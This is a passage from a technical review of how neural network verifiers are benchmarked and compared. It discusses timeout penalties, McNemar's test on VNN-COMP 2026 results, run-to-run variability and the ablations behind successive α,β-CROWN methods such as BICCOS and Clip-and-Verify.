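The penalty accounts for the fact that a failed run uses up the time without giving an answer. According to *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022), the 2021 competition for SAT solvers, which solve logic problems like 3-SAT, used k = 2. Studies of programs that choose a solver for each problem often use k = 10. The data don't determine k, and the choice of k changes the speedup from 10 to 49 in the ten-instance example.

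A larger k moves PAR closer to a plain count of timeouts. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) gives PAR-1, PAR-2 and PAR-10 scores for methods that reconstruct a system's behaviour from tests. With a limit of 300 seconds, the two best methods solved 213 and 175 of 240 instances. All three penalties rank them in the same order, but the second method's score is 1.8 times the first's with PAR-1, 2.0 times with PAR-2 and 2.3 times with PAR-10. As k grows, this ratio approaches the ratio of their timeouts, 65/27 or about 2.4, so the PAR-10 ratio mostly reflects how many instances each method solved.

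PAR-2 is more useful as a tie-breaker. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026), an evaluation of solvers for logic formulas with quantifiers, recommends it for ranking solvers that solved the same number of formulas.

Developers also tune their tools to the measure used. In the *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023), a solver called Drifters spent 100 seconds on preprocessing for every instance. This did not hurt its official ranking, which was based on solved count, but Drifters fell in a later ranking by PAR-2. The organisers point out that its developers would not have chosen this strategy if the official ranking had used PAR-2. An old verifier tuned for solved counts is at a similar disadvantage when a new paper compares run times.

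A PAR-2 average also gives more weight to timeouts on benchmarks with longer time limits. In VNN-COMP 2026, a benchmark of sentence classifiers had a limit of 20 seconds per instance, while six instances from an aerospace company had limits averaging one hour. In a PAR-2 average over both, a timeout on an instance with a one-hour limit counts as much as 180 timeouts on the sentence classifiers. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* therefore recommends rescaling PAR scores to a fixed range before comparing them across different limits.

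Survival analysis, a branch of statistics used in medical trials, avoids the timeout penalty because it can use a runtime known only to be "at least 1,000 seconds". *Run2Survive* (2020) applies it to choosing solvers, and tests other selection methods with three cruder ways of handling timeouts: dropping them, recording the time limit, and recording ten times the limit.

A cactus plot, the usual figure in verification papers, shows how many instances each verifier solves within every time limit. In the ten-instance example, the old verifier leads between 10 and 12 seconds, the two are level until 100 seconds, and the new one leads from then on. The old verifier's lead is almost invisible on a linear time axis that runs to 1,000 seconds, but a logarithmic axis shows it clearly.

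A cactus plot sorts each verifier's results separately, so it doesn't show which instances a verifier solved. Two verifiers with identical curves may have no solved instance in common. König (2025) makes the same objection to total counts in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. In the 2022 competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, yet each solved many instances that the other did not. A scatter plot with one point per instance, and one verifier's time on each axis, shows which instances each verifier solved.

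### Thirty-eight against thirty-three

Comparing two counts loses information in the same way. On the 60 hard instances that VNN-COMP 2026 drew from six networks with certified training, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Stony Brook University's Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, solved 33. Instances that both or neither solved don't favour either verifier, so whether the lead of five is more than luck depends on the discordant instances, those that exactly one of the two solved.

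Let b be the number that only the first verifier solved and c the number that only the second solved. If the verifiers were equally good, each discordant instance would be as likely to fall to one as to the other, like a fair coin. The exact form of McNemar's test calculates how often n = b + c coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. With m as the smaller of b and c,

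p = 2 · [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n instances, and p is capped at 1. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

The totals alone don't determine how many instances each verifier solved that the other didn't. With totals of 38 and 33, those counts could range from 5 and 0 to 27 and 22.

| Split | Discordant instances | p |
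|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 to 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 6 to 1 | 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 to 3 | 11 | 0.23 |
| 27 to 22 | 49 | 0.57 |

A lead of five misses the 0.05 threshold even with the most favourable split, 5 to 0. The smallest one-sided split that reaches it is 6 to 0.

Ladner and colleagues publish a run time for every tool and instance, so one can work out which instances each verifier solved. Both verifiers solved the same 32 instances, only α,β-CROWN solved another six, only Vibecheck solved another one, and neither solved the remaining 21. A split of 6 to 1 gives p = 0.125, so two equally good verifiers would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

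Of the seven discordant instances, α,β-CROWN alone proved five properties and found one counterexample, and Vibecheck alone found one counterexample. Certified accuracy counts only proofs, and for those the split is 5 to 0, with p = 0.0625. But choosing to leave out the counterexamples after seeing the results makes this p-value too optimistic.

An unpaired test comparing 38 of 60 with 33 of 60 as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.35. A paired test is more sensitive here because most instances are easy for both verifiers or too hard for both, and an unpaired test treats that variation in difficulty as noise.

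The observed gain, whose size the p-value does not measure, is 5/60, or 8.3 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from about 0 to 17 points. These data are compatible with no advantage and also with one twice as large as observed.

Comparing speeds on this benchmark gives a different result from comparing the number of instances solved. Vibecheck was faster than α,β-CROWN on at least 13 of the 32 instances that both solved, and α,β-CROWN was faster on at least 11. On one of those 32, α,β-CROWN took 69 seconds and Vibecheck took 246. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University that solved only 20 of the 60 instances, took 14 seconds on that instance. The time limit also affects how many instances a verifier solves. α,β-CROWN needed 298, 481 and 518 seconds for three of the six instances that it alone solved, so a limit of 250 seconds would have removed all three from its count.

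Detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 120 instances if the new verifier never loses an instance, because 5% of 120 gives the 6 to 0 split needed for p below 0.05. If the new verifier gains 10% of the instances and loses 5%, the net gain is the same, but the split on 120 instances is 12 to 6 and p is about 0.24. With 300 instances, the split is 30 to 15 and p falls to about 0.04. Even then, p would be above 0.05 by chance in a good share of repeated experiments. Many verification benchmarks have 60 to 200 instances, so they can confirm a gain of this size only if the new verifier loses few instances.

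### A sample of what?

McNemar's test treats the instances as independent draws from a population, and its conclusion is about that population. When the instances are 1,000 random test-set images verified on one network, the population is the images on which that network might run. Adding more images does not extend the conclusion to other networks.

The 60 hard instances do not fit this description. They were chosen by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, so they are not a random sample of images. They are also not independent, because ten come from each network, and a verifier that handles one architecture badly may fail on several of them together. One remedy is to treat each of the six networks as a single observation, but a verifier would then have to do better on all six to reach p = 0.031.

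A developer with a better bound may object that none of this is needed if a theorem guarantees that the new bound is sound and never looser than the old one. The new bound then proves everything the old one does, so c must be zero and the coin-toss hypothesis is already known to be false. If the new bound proves 5 extra properties out of 60, it is better on those 60 instances, and a p-value of 0.0625 is not evidence against that. Even one extra proof would be enough to show it. The best relaxation of Salman and colleagues is guaranteed in this way to be at least as tight as the greedy bound they compared it with.

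This reply is correct for bounds, but papers usually compare complete verifiers under a time limit. Such a verifier can lose instances when its bound is tightened, like instance B in the earlier invented example, so c is again an empirical quantity. Even for bounds, a guarantee proved in theory can fail in the implementation. A verifier that searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent can stop at a looser bound than the method it improves on, unless it also computes the old bound and keeps the tighter of the two.

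Even where the guarantee holds, it gives only the direction of the effect. Estimating how often the bound would help on other images requires sampling. If the 60 instances were a random sample, 5 extra proofs would put that rate between about 3% and 18%.

### The same verifier, run twice

Running the same verifier twice on the same instance can give different run times, and sometimes different answers, although the discussion so far has assumed one fixed run time per instance.

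Arithmetic on graphics processors is one reason a verifier's results can vary between runs. Computers round after every floating-point operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and for some operations the order in which they finish varies between runs. The resulting differences are tiny, but branch and bound can magnify them. If two neurons have almost the same priority for splitting, a change in the last digit can change which one is split first, and therefore the rest of the search tree.

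Random seeds have a more direct effect, because most verification runs begin with an attack that starts from random points. Seeds may partly explain the two counterexamples that separated α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. Vibecheck missed one that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier in the same competition, found in under three seconds. Ladner and colleagues report one time per tool and instance, so it is unclear whether Vibecheck would have found it with another seed.

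Researchers in integer programming have studied this problem for longer and call it performance variability. Andrea Lodi and Andrea Tramontani wrote a tutorial on it in 2013. Changes that leave the mathematical problem the same, such as listing the constraints in another order, can greatly change a solver's run time, because solvers often have to break ties between equally good choices and how they do so depends on the input order. The same applies to verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which uses integer programming on some smaller networks. A small code change can therefore appear to help when it only breaks ties differently.

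Hardware complicates comparisons between tools. VNN-COMP lets each team choose among three rented machines of about equal cost, one with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and two with fewer cores and one graphics processor each. The published times therefore depend on both the program and the machine. König also points out that a verifier that needs only one core per instance can work on many instances at once, while a verifier for graphics processors generally uses the whole device for one instance, so the first may finish a batch sooner even if it is slower on every instance.

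Start-up time matters most on easy instances. Ladner and colleagues measured it by running each tool on trivial networks and found minimum times from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, including 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 1.7 for Vibecheck. The published run times exclude this overhead. On many of the falsified instances from the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN takes about 0.31 seconds and Vibecheck about 1.17, so α,β-CROWN is nearly four times as fast. With start-up included, the times are about 5.9 and 2.9 seconds, and Vibecheck is twice as fast. Excluding the overhead suits a comparison of algorithms, but a user who restarts the program for each query also has to wait for start-up.

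Timing resolution also limits the measurement of very short runs. On the collision-avoidance networks, the recorded times of CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, are nearly all multiples of about 0.2 seconds (0.21, 0.41, 0.62, 0.82 and so on), probably because some part of its set-up checks only five times a second whether the run has finished. A 5% speedup on a one-second run would not show up in such data.

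Small speedups take many runs to measure. If the time on one instance varies by 10% from run to run (one standard deviation), the difference between two averages of r runs each has a standard error of 10% · √(2/r). A 5% speedup is twice this error when r is 32. One run on each of 32 instances would work as well only if the true speedup were the same on all of them, and it usually varies a great deal. In the ten-instance example, the speedup was 0.83 on nine instances and at least 10 on the last. Leaving out the last instance changes the overall geometric mean from a small gain to a loss.

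A simple control is to run the old verifier twice with different seeds and compare the results. If the two runs disagree on three of 60 instances, a new verifier's gain of three is not yet evidence that it is better.

### Many benchmarks, many chances

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks. If two verifiers were equally good and each benchmark had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The exact test has a lower false positive rate when there are few discordant instances. With seven, only a 7 to 0 split is significant, and equally good verifiers would produce one 1.6% of the time. But trying many benchmarks, radii and settings and then reporting the best result still risks a false positive.

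The Bonferroni correction, the simplest safeguard, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 24 tests the threshold becomes 0.0021, which requires a split of at least 10 to 0. One comparison between α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck meets this requirement. On a benchmark of 194 instances from computer systems such as database indexes, α,β-CROWN solved all 194 and Vibecheck solved 184, so the split must be 10 to 0. This result still assumes that the ten failures are independent, and if they all came from one network that Vibecheck cannot handle, they would amount to one failure.

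Verifiers can also be compared by benchmark instead of by instance. The two verifiers solved equally many instances on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved more on ten, and Vibecheck solved one more instance on the remaining benchmark. Leaving out the ties, a two-sided sign test on the 10-to-1 split gives p = 0.012. This supports a general advantage for α,β-CROWN better than the 60 hard instances do, provided that the benchmarks are a fair sample of verification problems. The size of the advantage varies, with three benchmarks accounting for 36 of the 56 instances in α,β-CROWN's total lead.

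Several practices from older fields reduce these problems. In SV-COMP, the yearly competition for programs that verify ordinary software, the organisers freeze the set of tasks about two weeks before the end of the training phase. Beyer and Strejček explain in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that a task changed after the freeze no longer counts. Every task comes with its expected answer, and the organisers publish packages for reproducing the results. The 2026 edition had 36,402 tasks for C programs alone, so sampling error was a much smaller concern than in a benchmark of 60.

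SV-COMP runs its tools with BenchExec, an open-source program that uses the Linux kernel to limit and measure the processor time and memory of a tool and every process it starts. A simple stopwatch script can miss these child processes or let two runs compete for the same memory. Processor time doesn't include work on a graphics processor, so verifiers that use one also need wall-clock times from an otherwise idle machine. Alternating the runs of the two verifiers also helps, because any gradual change in the machine then affects both equally.

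### What a claim of a 5% gain would have to report

- What the 5% refers to. Going from 60% to 63% certified accuracy is a relative gain of 5% but only three percentage points, and neither figure says anything about run time.
- The time limit, the treatment of timeouts, and the run times for every instance.
- How many instances both verifiers solved, only the old one, only the new one, and neither, with separate figures for proofs and counterexamples.
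- Whether a theorem guarantees that the new bound is never looser, and whether the claim is about the bound or about a complete verifier with a time limit.
- An interval for the size of the gain, which allows for several instances sharing a network.
- Results from several seeds, including a comparison of the old verifier with itself.
- The machine, the start-up time, and the settings of both verifiers.
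- Every benchmark that the developers tried, and which comparison they had chosen as the main one before they saw the results.

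## Developers' own experiments with tighter verifiers

Developers who propose a tighter bound usually add it to an existing verifier and run the old and new versions on the same instances. The longest series of such experiments is on α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026. Between 2020 and 2026, its developers and their collaborators tested optimised slopes, split conditions, cutting planes, clipping and lookahead branching, comparing each version with an earlier one. Most of the program stays the same from one paper to the next, so it is easier to attribute a gain to the new part than when comparing two unrelated tools.

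### From split conditions to cutting planes

This line of work builds on Xu and colleagues' *Fast and Complete* (2020), which ran bound propagation with optimised slopes on a graphics processor and used a linear programme to catch contradictory splits. *Beta-CROWN* made the linear programme unnecessary by giving each split condition a multiplier, β. For example, suppose the margin in a subproblem is at least x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the subproblem comes from the split x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. A verifier that ignores the split condition gets a bound of −1.5. It can instead subtract β(x₁ + x₂) from the margin, for any β ≥ 0. This term is never negative inside the subproblem, so subtracting it cannot raise the margin there, and the minimum of the remainder over the whole input box is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the inputs cancel and the bound is 0.5.

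The verifier searches for good values of β and the slopes together by gradient ascent. In 2021 its developers reported speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with linear programming. That figure reflects both the new bound and the use of a graphics processor.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends the multipliers to any linear inequality. An integer-programming solver generates cutting planes, and bound propagation then uses them without solving a linear programme. This works only if the solver can handle the network. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) tried the commercial solver CPLEX on networks with 5.4 million to over 30 million parameters. After 200 seconds, CPLEX had not finished the first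 linear programme and so had produced no cuts.

Their own method, BICCOS, takes cuts from the search itself. Give each unstable neuron a number z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Once the verifier has proved the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, no counterexample can lie there, and the inequality

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

excludes it from the rest of the search. This cut is useless in the tree it came from, because every other subproblem there has neuron 1 or neuron 3 active and satisfies the inequality anyway. BICCOS therefore drops the splits that contributed least to the bound and repeats the proof without them. If it succeeds with neuron 3 alone, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which also tightens subproblems where the verifier has not yet split neuron 3. Before the main search, BICCOS grows several shallow trees with different splits, since a cut found in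 one tree is valid in all of them.

### How many images each step gained

For Clip-and-Verify, the next method in the line, Zhou and colleagues reran its predecessors on their own machine, with a 64-core processor and one RTX 5090 graphics card, so four generations can be compared under the same conditions. The first row below combines seven small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of them adversarially trained, with 200 images each and a limit of 200 seconds per image. The other rows are competition benchmarks with their original time limits. The numbers of verified images for the small networks are calculated from the published percentages, and brackets show the gain over the previous column. The upper limit excludes images that were successfully attacked.

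| Networks | Images | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small networks | 1,400 | 716 | 758 (+42) | 775 (+17) | 779 (+4) | 830 |
| oval22 | 30 | 20 | 25 (+5) | 25 (0) | 27 (+2) | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 72 | 60 | 63 (+3) | 63 (0) | 64 (+1) | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 200 | 119 | – | 121 (+2) | 131 (+10) | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 200 | 135 | – | 138 (+3) | 144 (+6) | 157 |

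On the seven small networks, the gains in certified accuracy shrink from 3.0 percentage points to 1.2 and then 0.3. This is partly because fewer images remain to be certified, but each step also closed a smaller share of the remaining gap (37%, 24% and then 7%). The images left over are presumably the hardest. The last step certified four more images out of 1,400, and even if the new version lost none that the old one had certified, a split of 4 to 0 gives p = 0.125.

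The two benchmarks with larger networks show the opposite pattern. BICCOS gained five images out of 400 there, and clipping gained 16, or four percentage points. GCP-CROWN has no entry because its solver cannot handle networks of this size. So the gains shrink on networks that several generations of verifiers have already been applied to, while larger networks still leave a lot of room for improvement. The lead of ten images on cifar100-2024 is statistically significant by McNemar's test if the version with clipping failed on at most five images that BICCOS had verified without it. The published totals do not show how many such images there were.

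The size of a gain also depends on which older version the developers start from. On the seven small networks, adding clipping let β-CROWN verify 15 more images, GCP-CROWN 11 more and BICCOS four more. A comparison with β-CROWN alone would therefore have overstated the gain for a BICCOS user almost fourfold. Cuts and clipping apparently help with many of the same images on these networks. On the two larger benchmarks, clipping added 12 images for β-CROWN and 16 for BICCOS, so there the two techniques complement each other.

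Figures from different papers are much harder to compare. Zhou, Brix and colleagues verified 109 images (54.5%) with BICCOS on a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-B-Adv. When Zhou and colleagues ran BICCOS again, it verified 102, and clipping raised this to 103. Comparing the first paper's 109 with the second paper's 103 would wrongly suggest that clipping lost six images. β-CROWN's count changed much less, by at most two images on any of the ten benchmarks that the two papers share. BICCOS can switch optional parts on or off for each network, so different settings may explain its larger change.

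### Clip-and-Verify: many fewer subproblems, a little less time

β-CROWN and its successors improve the bound on the final margin but mostly keep the neuron ranges computed at the start. Clipping updates these ranges by reusing inequalities that bound propagation has already produced. A small example from Zhou and colleagues has two inputs, with x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, and two neurons,

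z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

The verifier has to prove that the output, ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), is never negative. Over the whole box, z₂ ranges from −13 to 5, so neuron 2 is unstable. The verifier then splits on neuron 1 and handles the case z₁ ≤ 0.

1. The split condition says that x₁ + 6 ≤ 7x₂.
2. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at most 1. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ is at least 5/7. The box shrinks from 3 by 3 to 2 by 2/7.
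3. On the smaller box z₂ is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7, or about −2.7. Neuron 2 is therefore inactive and no longer needs a relaxation.

This method, called relaxed clipping, shrinks the box once and uses the smaller box to tighten every neuron's range. Complete clipping keeps the slanted condition instead of replacing it with a box, and computes the best limit for each chosen neuron separately. In this example, it finds that z₂ is at most −3, which is exact. For a single condition, it again searches for the best multiplier, and for several conditions it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

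A verifier that splits inputs instead of neurons can use the linear bound on the margin to clip the input box. The property already holds wherever that bound is positive, so the search can discard that part of the box. A variant called reordering splits the box first and then clips each half, which usually removes more.

Complete clipping gives tighter ranges than relaxed clipping but takes longer for each subproblem. Its memory use grows with the product of the numbers of subproblems, neurons and conditions. The experiments with input splits ran on a 32-core machine with one RTX 4090. The table covers two of the three benchmarks. One is lsnc, which contains stability properties of neural controllers, and the other is nn4sys, a set of 194 instances from computer systems that α,β-CROWN solved completely in VNN-COMP 2026. The last three columns are calculated from the published totals, relative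 to the version without clipping.

| Benchmark and variant | Subproblems | Total time | Reduction in subproblems | Increase in time per subproblem | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc, no clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | – | – | – |
| lsnc, relaxed | 92.4 million | 99 s | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.16 |
| lsnc, complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 27× | 20× | 1.37 |
| nn4sys, no clipping | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | – | – | – |
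| nn4sys, relaxed | 2.7 million | 1,194 s | 1.6× | 1.2× | 1.32 |
| nn4sys, complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 2.1× | 3.7× | 0.56 |

Every variant verified 40 instances on lsnc and 194 on nn4sys, so clipping added no certificates on either benchmark. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer overall, because each one took almost four times as long. The looser variant worked better there, and reordering cut its time slightly further, to 1,166 seconds. On lsnc, cutting the number of subproblems by a factor of 27 made the verifier only 1.4 times as fast.

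Fixed overhead may partly explain why this speedup is small. The lsnc runs take only two to three seconds per instance on average. On the easier instances of a third benchmark, acasxu (the aircraft collision-avoidance networks), all variants take about one second, even though clipping halves the number of subproblems.

The way a timeout is counted can greatly affect the total times on acasxu. α,β-CROWN verified 138 instances without clipping and 139 with it. The reported total time fell from 281 seconds to 151 with relaxed clipping and 169 with complete clipping. But the published times for individual instances add up to only about 160 seconds for the version without clipping. The difference of about 120 seconds matches the time limit, so the total seems to include the timeout on the one instance that this version failed to verify, although the table's caption limits the total to verified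 instances. On the 138 instances that every variant verified, the times add up to about 160 seconds without clipping, 142 with relaxed clipping and 162 with complete clipping.

Most of the remaining saving comes from instance 73, which accounts for about three quarters of the subproblems that the old version visited on the benchmark. Relaxed clipping cut its time from 19.2 seconds to 2.7, and complete clipping cut it to 3.6. Complete clipping also solved the additional instance, number 65, in 6.9 seconds, while the old version had failed to solve it in 120. Clipping made little difference to typical instances of this benchmark.

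Zhou and colleagues also tried three much harder stability problems from earlier work by some of the same researchers, with a limit of three days each. On a model of a quadrotor drone, the version without clipping timed out, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On a version of the problem with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems. These are the best results for complete clipping, the tightest variant, and they suggest that tightness helps most when the search is very long, although three problems are a small sample.

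In an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method and keeps the rest, Zhou and colleagues varied how many neurons per layer receive complete clipping. They chose the neurons whose relaxation seemed to loosen the final bound most. The results below are for 200 images on CNN-A-Mix, one of the small CIFAR-10 networks. Each average covers only the images that its setting verified.

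| Neurons clipped per layer | Verified images | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 6,109 | 4.2 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.2 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.8 s |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.2 s |

Clipping every neuron produced the fewest subproblems but nearly doubled the average time, and one image that the intermediate settings verified reached the time limit. This comparison within one program shows the trade-off between the number of subproblems and the time each takes. The best level of tightness depends on the network. In a similar ablation on lsnc, every increase in the share of clipped neurons saved time, from 13.4 seconds with none clipped to 7.7 with all.

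### Gains from search order

A verifier can also become faster without a tighter bound, by choosing better neurons to split. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard method in α,β-CROWN, ranks the unstable neurons with a quick score, then tries splitting each of the top candidates and keeps the split that improves the bound most. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second level of splits before choosing. It does this for 15 candidates in each of the first five rounds of the search, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems, and uses FSB after that. Its lookahead score favours neurons whose split makes progress on both branches, because a split that helps only one leaves the other as hard as before.

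They tested this in α,β-CROWN on 1,072 instances from six benchmarks, with one A100 graphics card and time limits from 200 to 450 seconds. The old version solved 617 instances and the new one 619. The average time on instances proved by branch and bound fell by 8% to 22%, depending on the network. (Some entries in the published speedup column seem to be beside the wrong network. The values of 21.9% and 16.3%, for example, fit the average times only if they change places.)

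The paper's headline figure, up to 57% more solved instances, comes from Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors and uses different methods. On the NAP benchmark, lookahead raised the number of instances Marabou solved from 30 to 47 out of 235. Over all six benchmark sets, with the same underlying branching rule and a 30-minute limit, the number rose from 1,192 to 1,228, or 3%. The gain on NAP is also sensitive to the settings. When Davis and colleagues changed the parameter that their ablation calls lookahead depth from 5 to either 4 or 6, Marabou solved 36 NAP instances, a gain of six instead of 17.

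Lookahead in Marabou has a second benefit besides better splits. If a simulated split shows that some other neuron is inactive in both branches, that neuron is inactive in the original problem too, and the verifier no longer has to split it. This is a gain in tightness, and an ablation can separate it from the gain in search order. On a set of 120 instances from computer systems, Marabou solved 80 with any of the following settings:

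| Setting | Average time on solved instances |
|---|---|
| Original branching | 127 s |
| Lookahead, without the extra neuron information | 148 s |
| Lookahead, with it | 115 s |

On this benchmark the new splits alone made Marabou slower, and the tighter neuron ranges produced the entire speedup. On NAP the result was the reverse, and Marabou solved 47 instances with or without the tighter ranges. Davis and colleagues left the tighter ranges out of α,β-CROWN because using them there would not be sound. α,β-CROWN's slopes depend on the neuron ranges, so a tighter range in one layer can loosen the bound in the next, and the theorem behind the method fails. The speedup in α,β-CROWN therefore comes from the choice of splits alone.

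Verifiers can also change the order in which they visit existing subproblems. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) proposes a verifier called Oliva that first visits the subproblems it estimates are most likely to contain a counterexample. The estimate is based on how many splits led to the subproblem and how far below zero its bound is. In the paper's worked example, two open subproblems have bounds of −2 and −1.8. Oliva expands the one with the bound of −2, finds a real counterexample in one of its halves and stops, after two fewer visits than a first-come, first-served search. A second variant sometimes picks less promising subproblems at random, in case the estimate is misleading.

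On 690 problems from five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Oliva's largest speedups were 25-fold on MNIST and 80-fold on CIFAR-10, and it did best on falsified instances. This is expected, because a single counterexample ends the search, while a proof needs a positive bound for every subproblem, whatever the order. The paper reports verified and falsified instances separately, which is a simple way to distinguish a better search order from a better bound. Search order alone can reduce the share of undecided instances, but it does so by finding more counterexamples, which does not raise certified accuracy.

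BICCOS is an exception because its subproblems share information. Proofs near the top of the tree involve few splits and give short, widely useful cuts, so BICCOS visits those subproblems first. The visiting order therefore affects the bounds, which makes it harder to design an experiment that changes only the order or only the bounds.

### Gains from faster hardware

β-CROWN's average verification time has varied between experiments even though the algorithm stayed the same. On tinyimagenet-2024, Zhou, Brix and colleagues measured an average of 28.9 seconds per verified image, and Zhou and colleagues later measured 8.7 seconds. Both verified 135 images. The average fell from 15.5 to 8.2 seconds on cifar100-2024, with 119 images verified each time, and rose from 23 to 29 seconds on oval22, with 20 instances verified each time. The machines differed, and software and settings may have differed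 too, so we can't tell how much of the change came from hardware. The threefold speedup on tinyimagenet-2024, which added no certificates, is a useful comparison for the much smaller speedups that papers claim for new methods.

The separation is also difficult when a new algorithm suits a particular kind of hardware. Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programmes, on acasxu instance 65. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds, about 880 times as long. The bounds had similar average errors, 0.00085 and 0.0007 respectively. The comparison favoured Gurobi in one respect, because its time excluded the setup of each problem.

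The table lists these figures as averages per call over 30 million calls. At 0.0028 seconds each, 30 million calls would take 23 hours, but complete clipping took about seven seconds on the whole instance. The 0.0028 seconds must therefore be the time for a batch of problems that the graphics processor handles together. The factor of 880 is a fair measure of what a user gains, but it combines the effects of parallel processing and a simpler algorithm. Separating the two would also require running the clipping algorithm on the processor that Gurobi used.

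### When one changed part is enough to show a cause

If two versions of a verifier differ in only one part and run on the same machine with the same time limit and settings, that part is probably the cause of any consistent difference in their results. Zhou, Brix and colleagues tried to come close to these conditions by using the same branching rule throughout and rerunning β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN for each experiment, which they said was to reduce the influence of newer hardware. Zhou and colleagues likewise reran the direct predecessors on their own hardware and kept the settings and time limits that α,β-CROWN had used in the competitions. Davis and colleagues reported a separate comparison that excluded instances an attack or a single bound had already settled, since branching could not affect those.

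BICCOS changes several parts at once, so its developers tested them in stages. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN verified 95 images in their runs. Adding the inferred cuts, with shortening, raised this to 104, and the shallow trees added one more. An automatic mode that can also use cuts from an integer-programming solver reached 109. Nine of the 14 additional images therefore came with the paper's central idea. On MNIST, the automatic mode verified two fewer images than the basic version, so the additional parts did not help everywhere. Staged tests are also limited because, as the clipping results show, a part added late gets credit only for images that the earlier parts missed.

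Comparisons with other groups' tools are weaker evidence about what caused a difference in results. Zhou, Brix and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, copied many of these results from earlier papers and competition reports, and marked most of them as copied. In the BICCOS comparison on the small networks, the figures for one competing verifier come from runs with a time limit of 600 seconds instead of 200, and the limit for another is undocumented. Copying can also introduce discrepancies. For the verifier PyRAT, one paper gives 67 verified instances on cifar100-2024 and the other gives 68, although both cite the same competition report.

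The Clip-and-Verify results for input splits leave the source of the main baseline's times unclear. The row for α,β-CROWN without clipping has a symbol that elsewhere in the paper marks figures from the 2024 competition, but the description of the experiments says that all tools ran on hardware of equal cost. If the times did come from the competition, the speedups on lsnc and nn4sys partly reflect a different machine. The ablation on lsnc independently supports the speedup there, because it compares settings of one program.

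A verifier can also be a weak baseline if it lacks its developers' later improvements. Davis and colleagues built lookahead into the most recent α,β-CROWN, but their baseline solved 112 instances on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 129 on TinyImageNet with a limit of 360 seconds. In the Clip-and-Verify experiments, which had a limit of 100 seconds, plain β-CROWN verified 119 and 135 instances on the corresponding benchmarks, and the version with cuts and clipping verified 131 and 144. The newer baseline therefore probably ran without cuts and clipping. It is unknown whether lookahead would still save 8% to 22% of the time with both switched on. The gains from cuts and clipping overlap on small networks, so lookahead's gain may overlap with theirs too.

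Developers know their new method better than the old one, and they can adjust it until it works well on the benchmarks they report. Zhou and colleagues compared ways of choosing neurons for clipping on tinyimagenet-2024 and cifar100-2024, the same two benchmarks where clipping most increased the number of images BICCOS verified. On TinyImageNet, their preferred rule with 20 neurons per layer averaged 15.1 seconds, compared with 18.1 for a random choice of 20 and 22.7 for clipping all neurons. Choosing the rule on the test benchmarks makes the reported result somewhat optimistic, though the rule may well be the best one in general. Choosing the settings on a separate set of networks would have avoided this bias.

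The developers also choose the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues explain part of their selection. They considered all the competition benchmarks that suit input splits and kept the three that were hardest for that method. This is a sensible way to test a method meant for hard instances, but it overstates the gain that users would see on ordinary instances, as the easy acasxu instances indicate.

None of these comparisons shows how much the results vary between runs. Zhou, Brix and colleagues justify leaving out error bars by saying that verification results are deterministic. Whether a property holds is fixed, but whether a program proves it within 200 seconds depends on the machine and on small differences in the search. With the same time limit, β-CROWN verified 112 images on the network CNN-B-Adv-4 in the BICCOS experiments and 110 in the Clip-and-Verify experiments. That difference of two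 images equals the gain from adding clipping to BICCOS on the same network.

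## Independent comparisons, tuning and the choice of benchmarks

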